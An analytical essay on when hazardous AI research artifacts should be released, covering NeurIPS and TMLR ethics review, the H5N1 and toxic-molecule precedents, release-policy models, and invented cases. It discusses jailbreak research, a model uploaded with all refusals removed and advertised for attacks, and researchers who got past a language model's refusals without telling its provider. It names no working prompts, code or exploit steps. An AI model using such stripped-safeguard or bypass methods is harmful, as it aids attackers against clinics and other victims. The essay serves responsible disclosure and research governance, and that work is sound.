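NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has run an ethics review since 2020. Ordinary reviewers flag papers that worry them, and ethics reviewers then advise on the problem. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers accepted eight papers that year on condition that the authors fix an ethical problem, and all eight eventually passed. They rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time.

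| Year | Submissions | Flagged for ethics review | Reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (main track) | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | Eight accepted with conditions, one rejected |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (4.4%) | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditions for four dataset papers |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | Not given |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 (5.5%) | Not given |
| 2025 | 21,575 | Not given | Not given |

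The 2022 and 2023 counts come from NeurIPS (2023), though the 2022 organisers reported a slightly higher total of 500 flagged papers for their year. The 2024 count comes from a fact sheet, NeurIPS (2024). The equivalent fact sheet for 2025, NeurIPS (2025), gives only the number of ethics reviewers, which had risen from 377 to 641.

Very few of these cases seem to have centered on the release of a hazardous artifact. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports confirmed ethical problems in 31 papers from the datasets track and lists concerns such as consent, privacy and the collection of data from websites. Four of the papers had problems severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. The final decision belonged to the track's own chairs and isn't reported.

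Bengio and colleagues list attacks on publicly deployed systems, without adequate warning to the organisation affected, among the most common types of issue in the 2021 review. They add that ethics reviewers sometimes recommended restricting the distribution of data or code. Because only one main-track paper failed on ethical grounds, such recommendations were the main way reviewers could influence a release.

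Whether a paper receives an ethics review depends heavily on who reads it. In a 2021 experiment, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but they both flagged only three of the same papers. Flagging at random would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers on average, so the committees did better than chance, but a paper flagged by one had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other.

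The ethics reviewers also disagreed about whether there was an ethical issue in about a quarter of the papers that received two ethics reviews. An author who cites acceptance at NeurIPS as approval of a release should therefore be able to show that somebody flagged the artifact and that the reviewers discussed it.

### The current NeurIPS and TMLR rules

Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS still can't reject a paper. Under the main handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), the program chairs can reject one in extreme cases, whatever its scientific quality, and can also investigate after publication and revoke a paper's status. The call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026) describes rejection as a rare response to gross violations and says that authors whose papers were rejected in the past received guidance and an invitation to resubmit.

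Under the conference's Code of Ethics, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct, which is one of the weakest ways to restrict access. Authors who expose a weakness in a system should also follow its owner's disclosure procedure. The Code of Ethics prohibits circulating research that "facilitates illegal activity". Read literally, this could cover almost any working jailbreak, but the conference has been far more permissive in practice.

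NeurIPS (2026) has more specific rules for datasets and evaluation tools. Authors in this track must release their code at submission if the paper's main contribution is a reusable program, unless they have a convincing reason not to. Reviewers must be able to get a dataset without asking its creator personally. NeurIPS allows gated access in rare cases, when there is an ethical or public-interest reason and an established, efficient way to check credentials.

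A doctoral student who answers access requests by hand would probably not meet that standard. The requirement prevents authors from choosing their own critics, but it may lead someone without an institution's help to release openly or not submit at all. An archive or university that checks credentials for many datasets could solve this problem.

Reviewers can also object that a release is too open. The guidelines give the example of requesting an ethics review for a dataset that tests child-safety safeguards but doesn't seem to have appropriate gated access. A reviewer who knows the field can suggest a fix directly. This is one of the few official examples about whether an artifact is too easy to get.

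If a new adversarial attack could give malicious people an advantage, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) expects authors to describe the danger and include defences or other ways to reduce the risk. Only 31% of the papers in Happe and Cito's audit gave defenders any advice, so most would have struggled to meet this expectation. Like NeurIPS, TMLR reserves rejection for rare violations of key ethical principles.

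TMLR also suggests replacing a harmful application when it is incidental to the paper's contribution. Its example is to demonstrate a classification method on birds rather than on people's ethnicity. Researchers who develop a new jailbreak method could similarly publish examples that get a model to reveal a harmless secret word, and leave out the ones that produce instructions for a crime. This substitution wouldn't work for research on whether the method defeats safeguards on dangerous subjects in particular.

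Precedents for rejecting a hazardous release are hard to find because NeurIPS makes most of its reviews public only for accepted papers. It shows rejected papers on OpenReview, the site that handles its reviewing, only if the authors opt in within two weeks. Even for accepted papers, the authors decide whether to publish the ethics review. Bengio and colleagues don't name the paper rejected in 2021 or describe its subject. Authors who search the public record will therefore find many accepted attack papers and few refusals, regardless of what reviewers have said in private.

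### The H5N1 bird flu papers

Biologists had a much more public dispute over whether to publish hazardous research. In 2011, groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for flu in people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

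In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, made a nonbinding recommendation that the journals publish the conclusions without the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. *Science* indicated that its response would depend on whether the government created a way to give the missing details to researchers who needed them.

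Nobody managed to set up such a system quickly. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board examined revised versions and changed its advice in March, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. It concluded that the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse and that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. Fouchier had to obtain an export licence from the Dutch government before *Science* published his in June.

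This outcome is a poor precedent for uploading a hazardous artifact, though people sometimes cite it as a victory for open publication. The journals published descriptions of the viruses, which stayed in secure laboratories. An uncensored model is closer to the virus than to the paper, because someone who downloads it doesn't have to make anything. Supporters of publication could also identify who would use the findings, because laboratories that monitor flu in many countries could look for the mutations.

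The dispute shows why a system for controlling access has to exist before anyone needs it. The board first proposed a form of gated access, which failed largely because nobody had a workable way to decide who should receive the details. The journals then had to choose between publishing in full and leaving out information that some health researchers needed. A conference that wants authors to restrict dangerous datasets could avoid this problem by arranging a trusted archive in advance.

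### The toxic molecules paper

In 2022, the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, a short comment by Fabio Urbina and colleagues. Urbina worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that used software to design possible medicines. The software normally avoided toxic molecules. For a conference organised by a Swiss government laboratory, the researchers tested what would happen if it looked for them instead.

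In less than six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. These included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, as well as new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers didn't make any of the substances, so the predictions remained untested.

"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery", a 2022 comment, reported that a drug-discovery model could be altered to design toxic molecules. It withheld the new molecules' structures, and the altered software was not released. It also recommended that developers consider offering such models through a hosted service and sharing code and data on request. NeurIPS now lists the comment as further reading on dual use in its Code of Ethics.

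The decision to withhold the list of new molecules illustrates the necessity test well. The research question was whether ordinary drug-design software could be used to design poisons. The number of molecules and the fact that they included known weapons were enough to answer it. The list would have helped poisoners far more than policymakers. Without it, other chemists could not check how realistic the predictions were, but a government laboratory could have done so in confidence.

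Publishing the comment still added some risk, because readers learned that the idea worked. Urbina and colleagues acknowledged that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. Similarly, readers of a jailbreak paper that withholds its prompts can still learn how to recreate them. Leaving out the artifact makes misuse harder but not impossible, so authors still have to justify publishing the description.

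### What reviewers cannot control

Reviewers decide whether a paper appears at their conference or in their journal, but not whether its authors release the artifact it describes. USENIX lets authors post a preprint, give talks and disclose vulnerabilities to the public during review. NeurIPS also allows preprints that name the authors. In the second round for USENIX Security 2026, authors submitted papers on 5 February and received decisions on 14 May. An attack program uploaded on the day of submission would have been public for 14 weeks before the reviewers ruled, long enough for copies to spread beyond recall, as happened with GPT-4chan within days.

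Some researchers publish without a reviewer's approval. Happe and Cito found 19 papers by following citations, mostly preprints, and 35 through an academic database. In the first group, 68% released code or prompts, compared with 40% in the second, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The preprints also discussed ethics more often, so there is no sign that their authors were generally more careless.

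Rejecting a paper can remove a safeguard. If reviewers accept a jailbreak paper on condition that the authors restrict access to the prompts, the authors have a reason to comply because they want the publication. If the reviewers reject it, the authors can still post the prompts publicly and submit to another conference. This is an argument for conditional acceptance when a safer release is possible, but not for accepting a paper whose benefits don't justify its harms.

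NeurIPS forbids reviewers to discuss a submission with outsiders, so a reviewer who discovers that the authors never warned a vendor can't contact the vendor. The reviewer has to raise the problem with the conference, which can ask the authors to warn the vendor. NeurIPS also runs a hotline for reporting violations of its Code of Ethics.

The penalties mainly affect people with academic careers. NeurIPS can revoke a publication and inform the authors' institutions, which would worry a doctoral student but not an anonymous uploader who never wanted to publish. If the file is already on a hub, reviewers can ask the authors to gate or delete their own copy, but only the hub can act against copies on other accounts. Reviewers have more influence over anything the authors haven't uploaded yet, such as the harmful replies from a dataset or a more capable version of an attack program.

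## Combining the answers into a decision

A judge who has worked through the tests knows how much risk the release adds, whether research needs the artifact, how convincing the stated purpose is, and which forms of release would do. Adding these up like exam marks would be a mistake, because a good answer to one test can't replace a missing answer to another. It works better to take them in this order:

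1. If no definite research question needs the artifact, reject the research claim.
2. If one does, find the least hazardous form of release that would still answer it.
3. Estimate the added risk of that form, and check that the expected research gain is larger.
4. Rely on the releaser's promises only as far as the evidence of a real purpose allows. If a gate is safe only because a doubtful releaser promises to vet applicants, treat it as open release.

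For an artifact that research does need, the result depends mainly on two answers:

| | Convincing purpose | Doubtful purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Negligible added risk** | Open release | Open release with an accurate label |
| **High added risk** | Restricted release | Refusal |

Suppose someone with a doubtful purpose uploads a stripped copy of a three-year-old model that is too weak to help with anything dangerous. Removing it would protect almost nobody, so a moderator can leave it up, provided the page states plainly what the model does. If the added risk is high, the moderator allows a sincere releaser only a restricted form, or refuses the release if even the narrowest useful form would do more harm than good. A refusal applies only to the file, so the releaser can still publish a paper or a redacted version.

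The need for the artifact comes first because releasing it has no research benefit without that need. Suppose a sincere team has a fraud study worth $1 million to the public, and a written description would deliver all of that value. Releasing the working scam scripts too would add no benefit and, say, $20,000 of fraud, however honest the team or important its question. A low added risk doesn't make the artifact necessary either. It may be a good reason for a hub to tolerate the file as an ordinary upload, but not as research.

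### Who has to prove the case

The judge often has too little evidence to reach an answer. Perhaps nobody knows how many people could already do what the file allows, or whether any laboratory would use it. The decision then depends on whether the releaser must justify publishing the file or the objector must justify stopping its release.

Supporters of openness put the burden of proof on those who object to a release. Their best argument is that restrictions bind only the people who obey them. During the July 2026 break-in, safeguards on commercial models blocked Hugging Face staff's forensic work, while "the attacker was bound by no usage policy". The programmer Willison (2026) called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

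Secrecy also protects less than it used to. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, point out that AI agents can find the same flaw independently and cheaply, and that turning a published patch into an attack now takes hours instead of days or weeks. Defenders who are never shown an attack then learn about it after attackers do.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives this argument a mathematical form. If a developer withholds a model, each group looks for a substitute and has a constant chance per year of finding one. The capability that release would add for a group after a given time is:

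*added capability = usefulness × e^(−search rate × years)*

The exponential is the chance that the group still has no substitute. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, who can steal models or buy access through intermediaries, and 0.70 a year for ordinary defenders. After one year, the chance of still having no substitute is 39% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it helps the defenders more.

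Rules that put the burden on researchers can also do a lot of damage. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, added intrusion software to their list of controlled goods. Happe and colleagues say this hindered routine work such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders and paying foreign researchers for reports. After a backlash, the United States declined to apply the rule as written, and its scope was later narrowed.

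People who want the releaser to justify publication argue that release is irreversible. A judge can later approve a file that was wrongly refused, but can't get the copies back after wrongly approving one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls this the "irreversibility dilemma" of open-weight models. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of models without safeguards don't outweigh their risks, and that she stresses this loss of control.

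Two sets of recommendations offer a procedure for making the decision. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers offer a model through controlled access first, and publish the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient time. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Both still allow open release. For example, before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested the larger one on practical biology and found it only 1.2 percentage points behind its best closed model. Other leading open-weight models did about as well, and OpenAI released the models.

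Commey's formula also supports the case against release. Opportunistic attackers have a search rate close to zero, so release gives them nearly the full capability, which is more than either of the other groups gains. If there are enough of these attackers, their combined gain can outweigh the gain to defenders.

Releasing a hazardous AI artifact is less like disclosing a software flaw than supporters of openness often assume. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) warns that the debate about publishing AI research has borrowed heavily from the debate about disclosing software flaws, although what suits one field may not suit the other. Publishing a software flaw can push the vendor to fix it, but publishing an uncensored model puts no comparable pressure on anyone because its original developer can't repair the copies.

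### What the formal models support

Landolt and colleagues modelled the release of a new AI model as a game in which a laboratory decides when attackers and defenders get the model, and the two sides then race to exploit or patch software flaws. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, whereas attackers only have to find the flaw and build an exploit. When both sides got each new model at the same time, attacks became more frequent and defenders were hardly better off.

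Giving defenders a head start worked better than releasing the model to everyone or withholding it from everyone. It was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on which pair of successive models the researchers compared. For Claude Mythos Preview, the best head start was about 168 days, and it cut the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with public release.

The length of the head start is much less certain than its direction. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on how much a delay harms a laboratory, and they estimated how often each step succeeds by having a language model play five different experts. A head start also requires that attackers lack the new capability. They may not have unpublished attack code, but an uncensored copy of a public model rarely gives them a new capability, because they can already download the original and remove its safeguards.

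Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. That last policy is the closest match to releasing an uncensored model. Safeguards helped even though skilled attackers could remove them, because they deterred casual misusers.

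These percentages depend on the range of assumptions, so they aren't the odds that a policy is right. Controlled access was best in 32.3% of combinations with a wider range and only 7.7% with a narrower one. The effect of opportunistic misuse is more informative. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses a different model, which includes legal liability, and also finds that withholding, staged access and immediate release can each be best.

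A fixed burden of proof is therefore hard to defend for either side. Happe and colleagues already vary theirs, since they generally favour open weights for transparency and defenders' access but recommend keeping models with offensive cyber capabilities closed and checking their users' identities.

### A burden that grows with the stakes

A judge can make the burden depend on how bad the harm could be and how much of it nobody could stop. Suppose a release either turns out well and brings a net gain, or turns out badly and brings a net loss. If the publisher can withdraw the artifact at the first sign of trouble, only part of that loss occurs. The release is worthwhile if:

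*chance it turns out well × gain > chance it turns out badly × loss that withdrawal can't prevent*

The two chances add up to 100%, so the judge can work out how confident to be before approving:

*confidence needed = unpreventable loss ÷ (gain + unpreventable loss)*

| Invented example | Gain if it turns out well | Loss if it turns out badly | Share of loss that withdrawal can't prevent | Confidence needed |
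|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the releaser's own servers | $100,000 | $100,000 | 10% | 9% |
| The same model as a download | $100,000 | $100,000 | 100% | 50% |
| A more dangerous model as a download | $100,000 | $1.9 million | 100% | 95% |

At 9%, the objector has to supply most of the evidence, and a presumption of good intent like GitHub's makes sense. At 95%, the releaser has to supply nearly all of it, and a default of sharing like USENIX's would wrongly put that burden on the objector.

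Most judges will have only rough guesses to put into the formula, but they can still use it to compare cases. Releasers can also use it to see how to make a release easier to justify. For example, offering the model as a hosted service instead of a download lowers the confidence needed from 50% to 9%.

To meet the 95% standard, the releaser has to prove only that the added risk is small, for example by showing that an equally capable file is already easy to get. Critics may object that the standard amounts to a ban because nobody can prove that a file will never cause a disaster, but it doesn't require that proof. If the releaser has no evidence that the added risk is small and the possible harm is very large, refusing open release is the right result.

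### Who pays for mistakes

A judge can err by blocking useful research or by accepting a pretext, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Wybitul describes the same problem in a model's refusals, where any threshold the developer sets leads the model to refuse some honest users and comply with some harmful requests.

Suppose a hub receives 100 hazardous uploads, of which 20 have a real research purpose:

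| Standard of review | Real projects approved | Pretexts approved |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 12 of 20 | 4 of 80 |
| Lenient | 18 of 20 | 32 of 80 |

The lenient standard lets through six more real projects than the strict one, but also 28 more pretexts. Suppose blocking a real project loses $10,000 of benefit. If each pretext causes $1,000 of harm, the lenient standard is better, because it gains $60,000 of benefit and adds $28,000 of harm. If each pretext causes $20,000 of harm, the added harm is $560,000 and the strict standard is far better. A hub should therefore apply a stricter standard to working exploits than to insulting poems.

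Blocking useful research and approving a release on a false pretext harm different people. If a judge blocks useful research, the researcher loses time and perhaps a publication, and people the work would have protected stay exposed without knowing it. Approving a pretext harms fraud victims, harassed classmates or a hospital whose network goes down, none of whom had a say in the decision and who usually can't trace the harm back to the released file.

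Most of the people deciding bear little of the harm from either releasing or withholding an artifact. An author gains a publication or an audience from releasing it and rarely suffers the consequences of misuse. Commey accounts for this by assuming that a private laboratory counts only part of the harm its release causes. A moderator is biased toward restriction, because a newspaper may report a crime committed with a hosted file but will hardly ever report that an experiment couldn't be run without one.

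A refusal can do harm even if it is reversible, because a defender who needs a tool during an attack isn't helped by winning an appeal three months later.

### Reasons, appeal and review

Written reasons should identify the exact file and version, the test it failed and the evidence that would change the result. Without these reasons, as in the October 2026 removal that Stokel-Walker reported, an uploader can't tell whether to change the title, restrict access or give up. The judge can publish a short version and send sensitive details privately, so that the explanation doesn't help people misuse the artifact.

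Commey suggests that the record of the risk include how long each group would need to find an adequate substitute, how much capability the release would add for them, and how many people would gain access for the first time. Happe and colleagues want publication venues to require authors to assess the balance between help for defenders and help for attackers, the safeguards, whether anyone can undo the release, and how easily people can use the artifact. A written record is also fair to the releaser. If a much stronger AI model later makes an attack program dangerous, the record will show what people could reasonably have foreseen when they approved its release.

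Someone other than the original judge should hear the appeal. In the meantime, the file should stay restricted if the hazard is severe but can stay up if the hazard is mild. The appeal needs a deadline, or a hub could block a file indefinitely without formally refusing it.

Each decision should also have a review date, since added risk can rise or fall. A year may be reasonable for a collection of old jailbreaks, but three months is safer for an attack program, whose users can plug in newer models. If a released file turns out to be worse than expected, a hub can still stop hosting it and refuse the next version.

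### Invented case: a red-team dataset with harmful answers

A university team wants to upload 6,000 requests for help with investment fraud, each with a model's reply. The model complied 2,000 times, and former fraud investigators rated 150 of those replies as ready to use. The team wants other researchers to use the data to test graders, the programs that classify answers as harmful or harmless.

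The requests add little risk because anyone could write them. The 150 best replies add much more, since the team has found nothing similar online and the investigators' ratings would save a swindler the work of sorting them. As with JailbreakQR, the research needs replies. The purpose is convincing because the team registered its question a year earlier, kept all the failed attempts and told the model's developer about the problem four months ago.

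Open release fails the necessity test because the team can't name a project that a narrower release would prevent. The judge lets the team publish the requests and labels openly. The university's data archive will give the ordinary replies to applicants whose supervisors confirm a project. The team will keep the 150 dangerous replies, much as Maple and colleagues kept their jailbreak prompts. Other researchers can send a grader for the team to run on those replies. The judge will review the arrangement in a year and ask how many applicants the archive has refused.

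The team could publish everything if a popular free model turned out to give equally workable answers to the same plain requests, because the 150 replies would then save a scammer very little.

### Invented case: an uncensored model advertised for attacks

A two-week-old account uploads a version, with refusals removed, of a powerful open-weight model released last month. The title includes "offensive operations, zero refusals", and the description says "for research purposes only". The page lists working ransomware among the model's achievements. A moderator asks what the research question is and which task the original model refused. The uploader answers only that security professionals need such tools.

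The added risk is high because the original model can build working exploits, and this is the first finished version to download with its refusals removed. The purpose is doubtful because the advertising is aimed at attackers and the uploader can't state a research question. Weidmann says that most demand for such models comes from legitimate research, and Woodward accepts that they help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, as 何 reports. These claims do little to justify the release, since both could be true even if nobody needs this particular upload.

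The upload would fail the necessity test even if some testers needed fewer refusals. The uploader removed all refusals, including those about explosives and poisons, which have nothing to do with testing a network. Arditi has called for research into a middle ground between models that their developers fully control and models with almost no restrictions. A version that relaxed only the refusals relevant to security work would be closer to that middle ground.

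The moderator removes the model and explains that changing the title won't get it reinstated, because the title affected only the judgement about purpose. Requiring users to tick a box wouldn't be enough either, since anyone can tick it. The uploader has 30 days to appeal to a different moderator, and the hub will reconsider the decision in six months.

The decision would change if an established security company showed records of authorised tests that the ordinary model had refused and the stripped one had completed, and offered to run the stripped model on its own servers for testers whose identity and contracts it had checked. The hub could then list that service, but it would still not offer the file for download.

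### Invented case: attack code for an unfixed target

A security conference accepts a paper about a program that uses a language model to break into remote-access software that 40,000 medical clinics use. The researchers tested the program only on their own isolated copy of the software. They told the vendor about the flaw it exploits on 2 March, and the vendor confirmed the flaw and promised a patch for September. The conference wants the code in a public archive by 1 July.

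The purpose is convincing and the research is useful, but nobody else has published an exploit for this flaw, and a break-in could close a clinic. The conference's artifact committee can check the results by running the code confidentially, so other researchers need the code only to build on the work.

Industry custom would now allow the authors to publish. Landolt and colleagues give the usual deadline as 90 days, with a possible extension of 30, and the longer period ended on 30 June. The deadline is meant to pressure slow vendors, but here publishing would put the clinics at risk for the vendor's delay. The authors can keep up the pressure by announcing that a serious flaw exists, naming the vendor and telling clinics how to limit remote access until the patch arrives.

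The code has two parts that need different treatment. The exploit works on one flaw, so delaying its release protects people while the vendor prepares a patch. The rest is a general program that could attack other targets. Happe and colleagues explain that telling a vendor about such a program is hardly practical because it isn't aimed at any particular flaw. Waiting until September to release it would not make it safer.

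The chairs accept the paper and require the committee to check all the code privately. The general program goes into an archive that verifies applicants and their projects. The exploit stays private until at least 90% of clinics have installed the vendor's patch. Releasing it on the day the patch comes out would be too early, since software companies take about 63 days on average to fix known flaws, according to the figures Landolt and colleagues use.

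The authors also got past the language model's refusals during their tests and never reported this to its provider. Happe and Cito include such reports in their checklist for papers on attack programs, and the chairs make reporting to the provider a condition of acceptance.

The chairs set a review for 1 October, because a delay helps only if clinics install the patch before attackers find the flaw. In one of Commey's examples, defenders deploy so slowly compared with attackers that a one-year head start has only an 11% chance of working, and even an unlimited one would leave the chance at about 11%. If the vendor still hasn't issued a patch by then, the chairs will have to consider whether the secrecy is protecting anyone.

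Evidence that criminals were already using the same exploit against clinics would reverse the decision to keep it private. Withholding it would then protect few people, while the clinics' security staff would need the code to check whether their temporary defences work. That same day, the authors should give the code to those staff and to the companies that protect the clinics' networks. The chairs should decide within a week whether to publish it.
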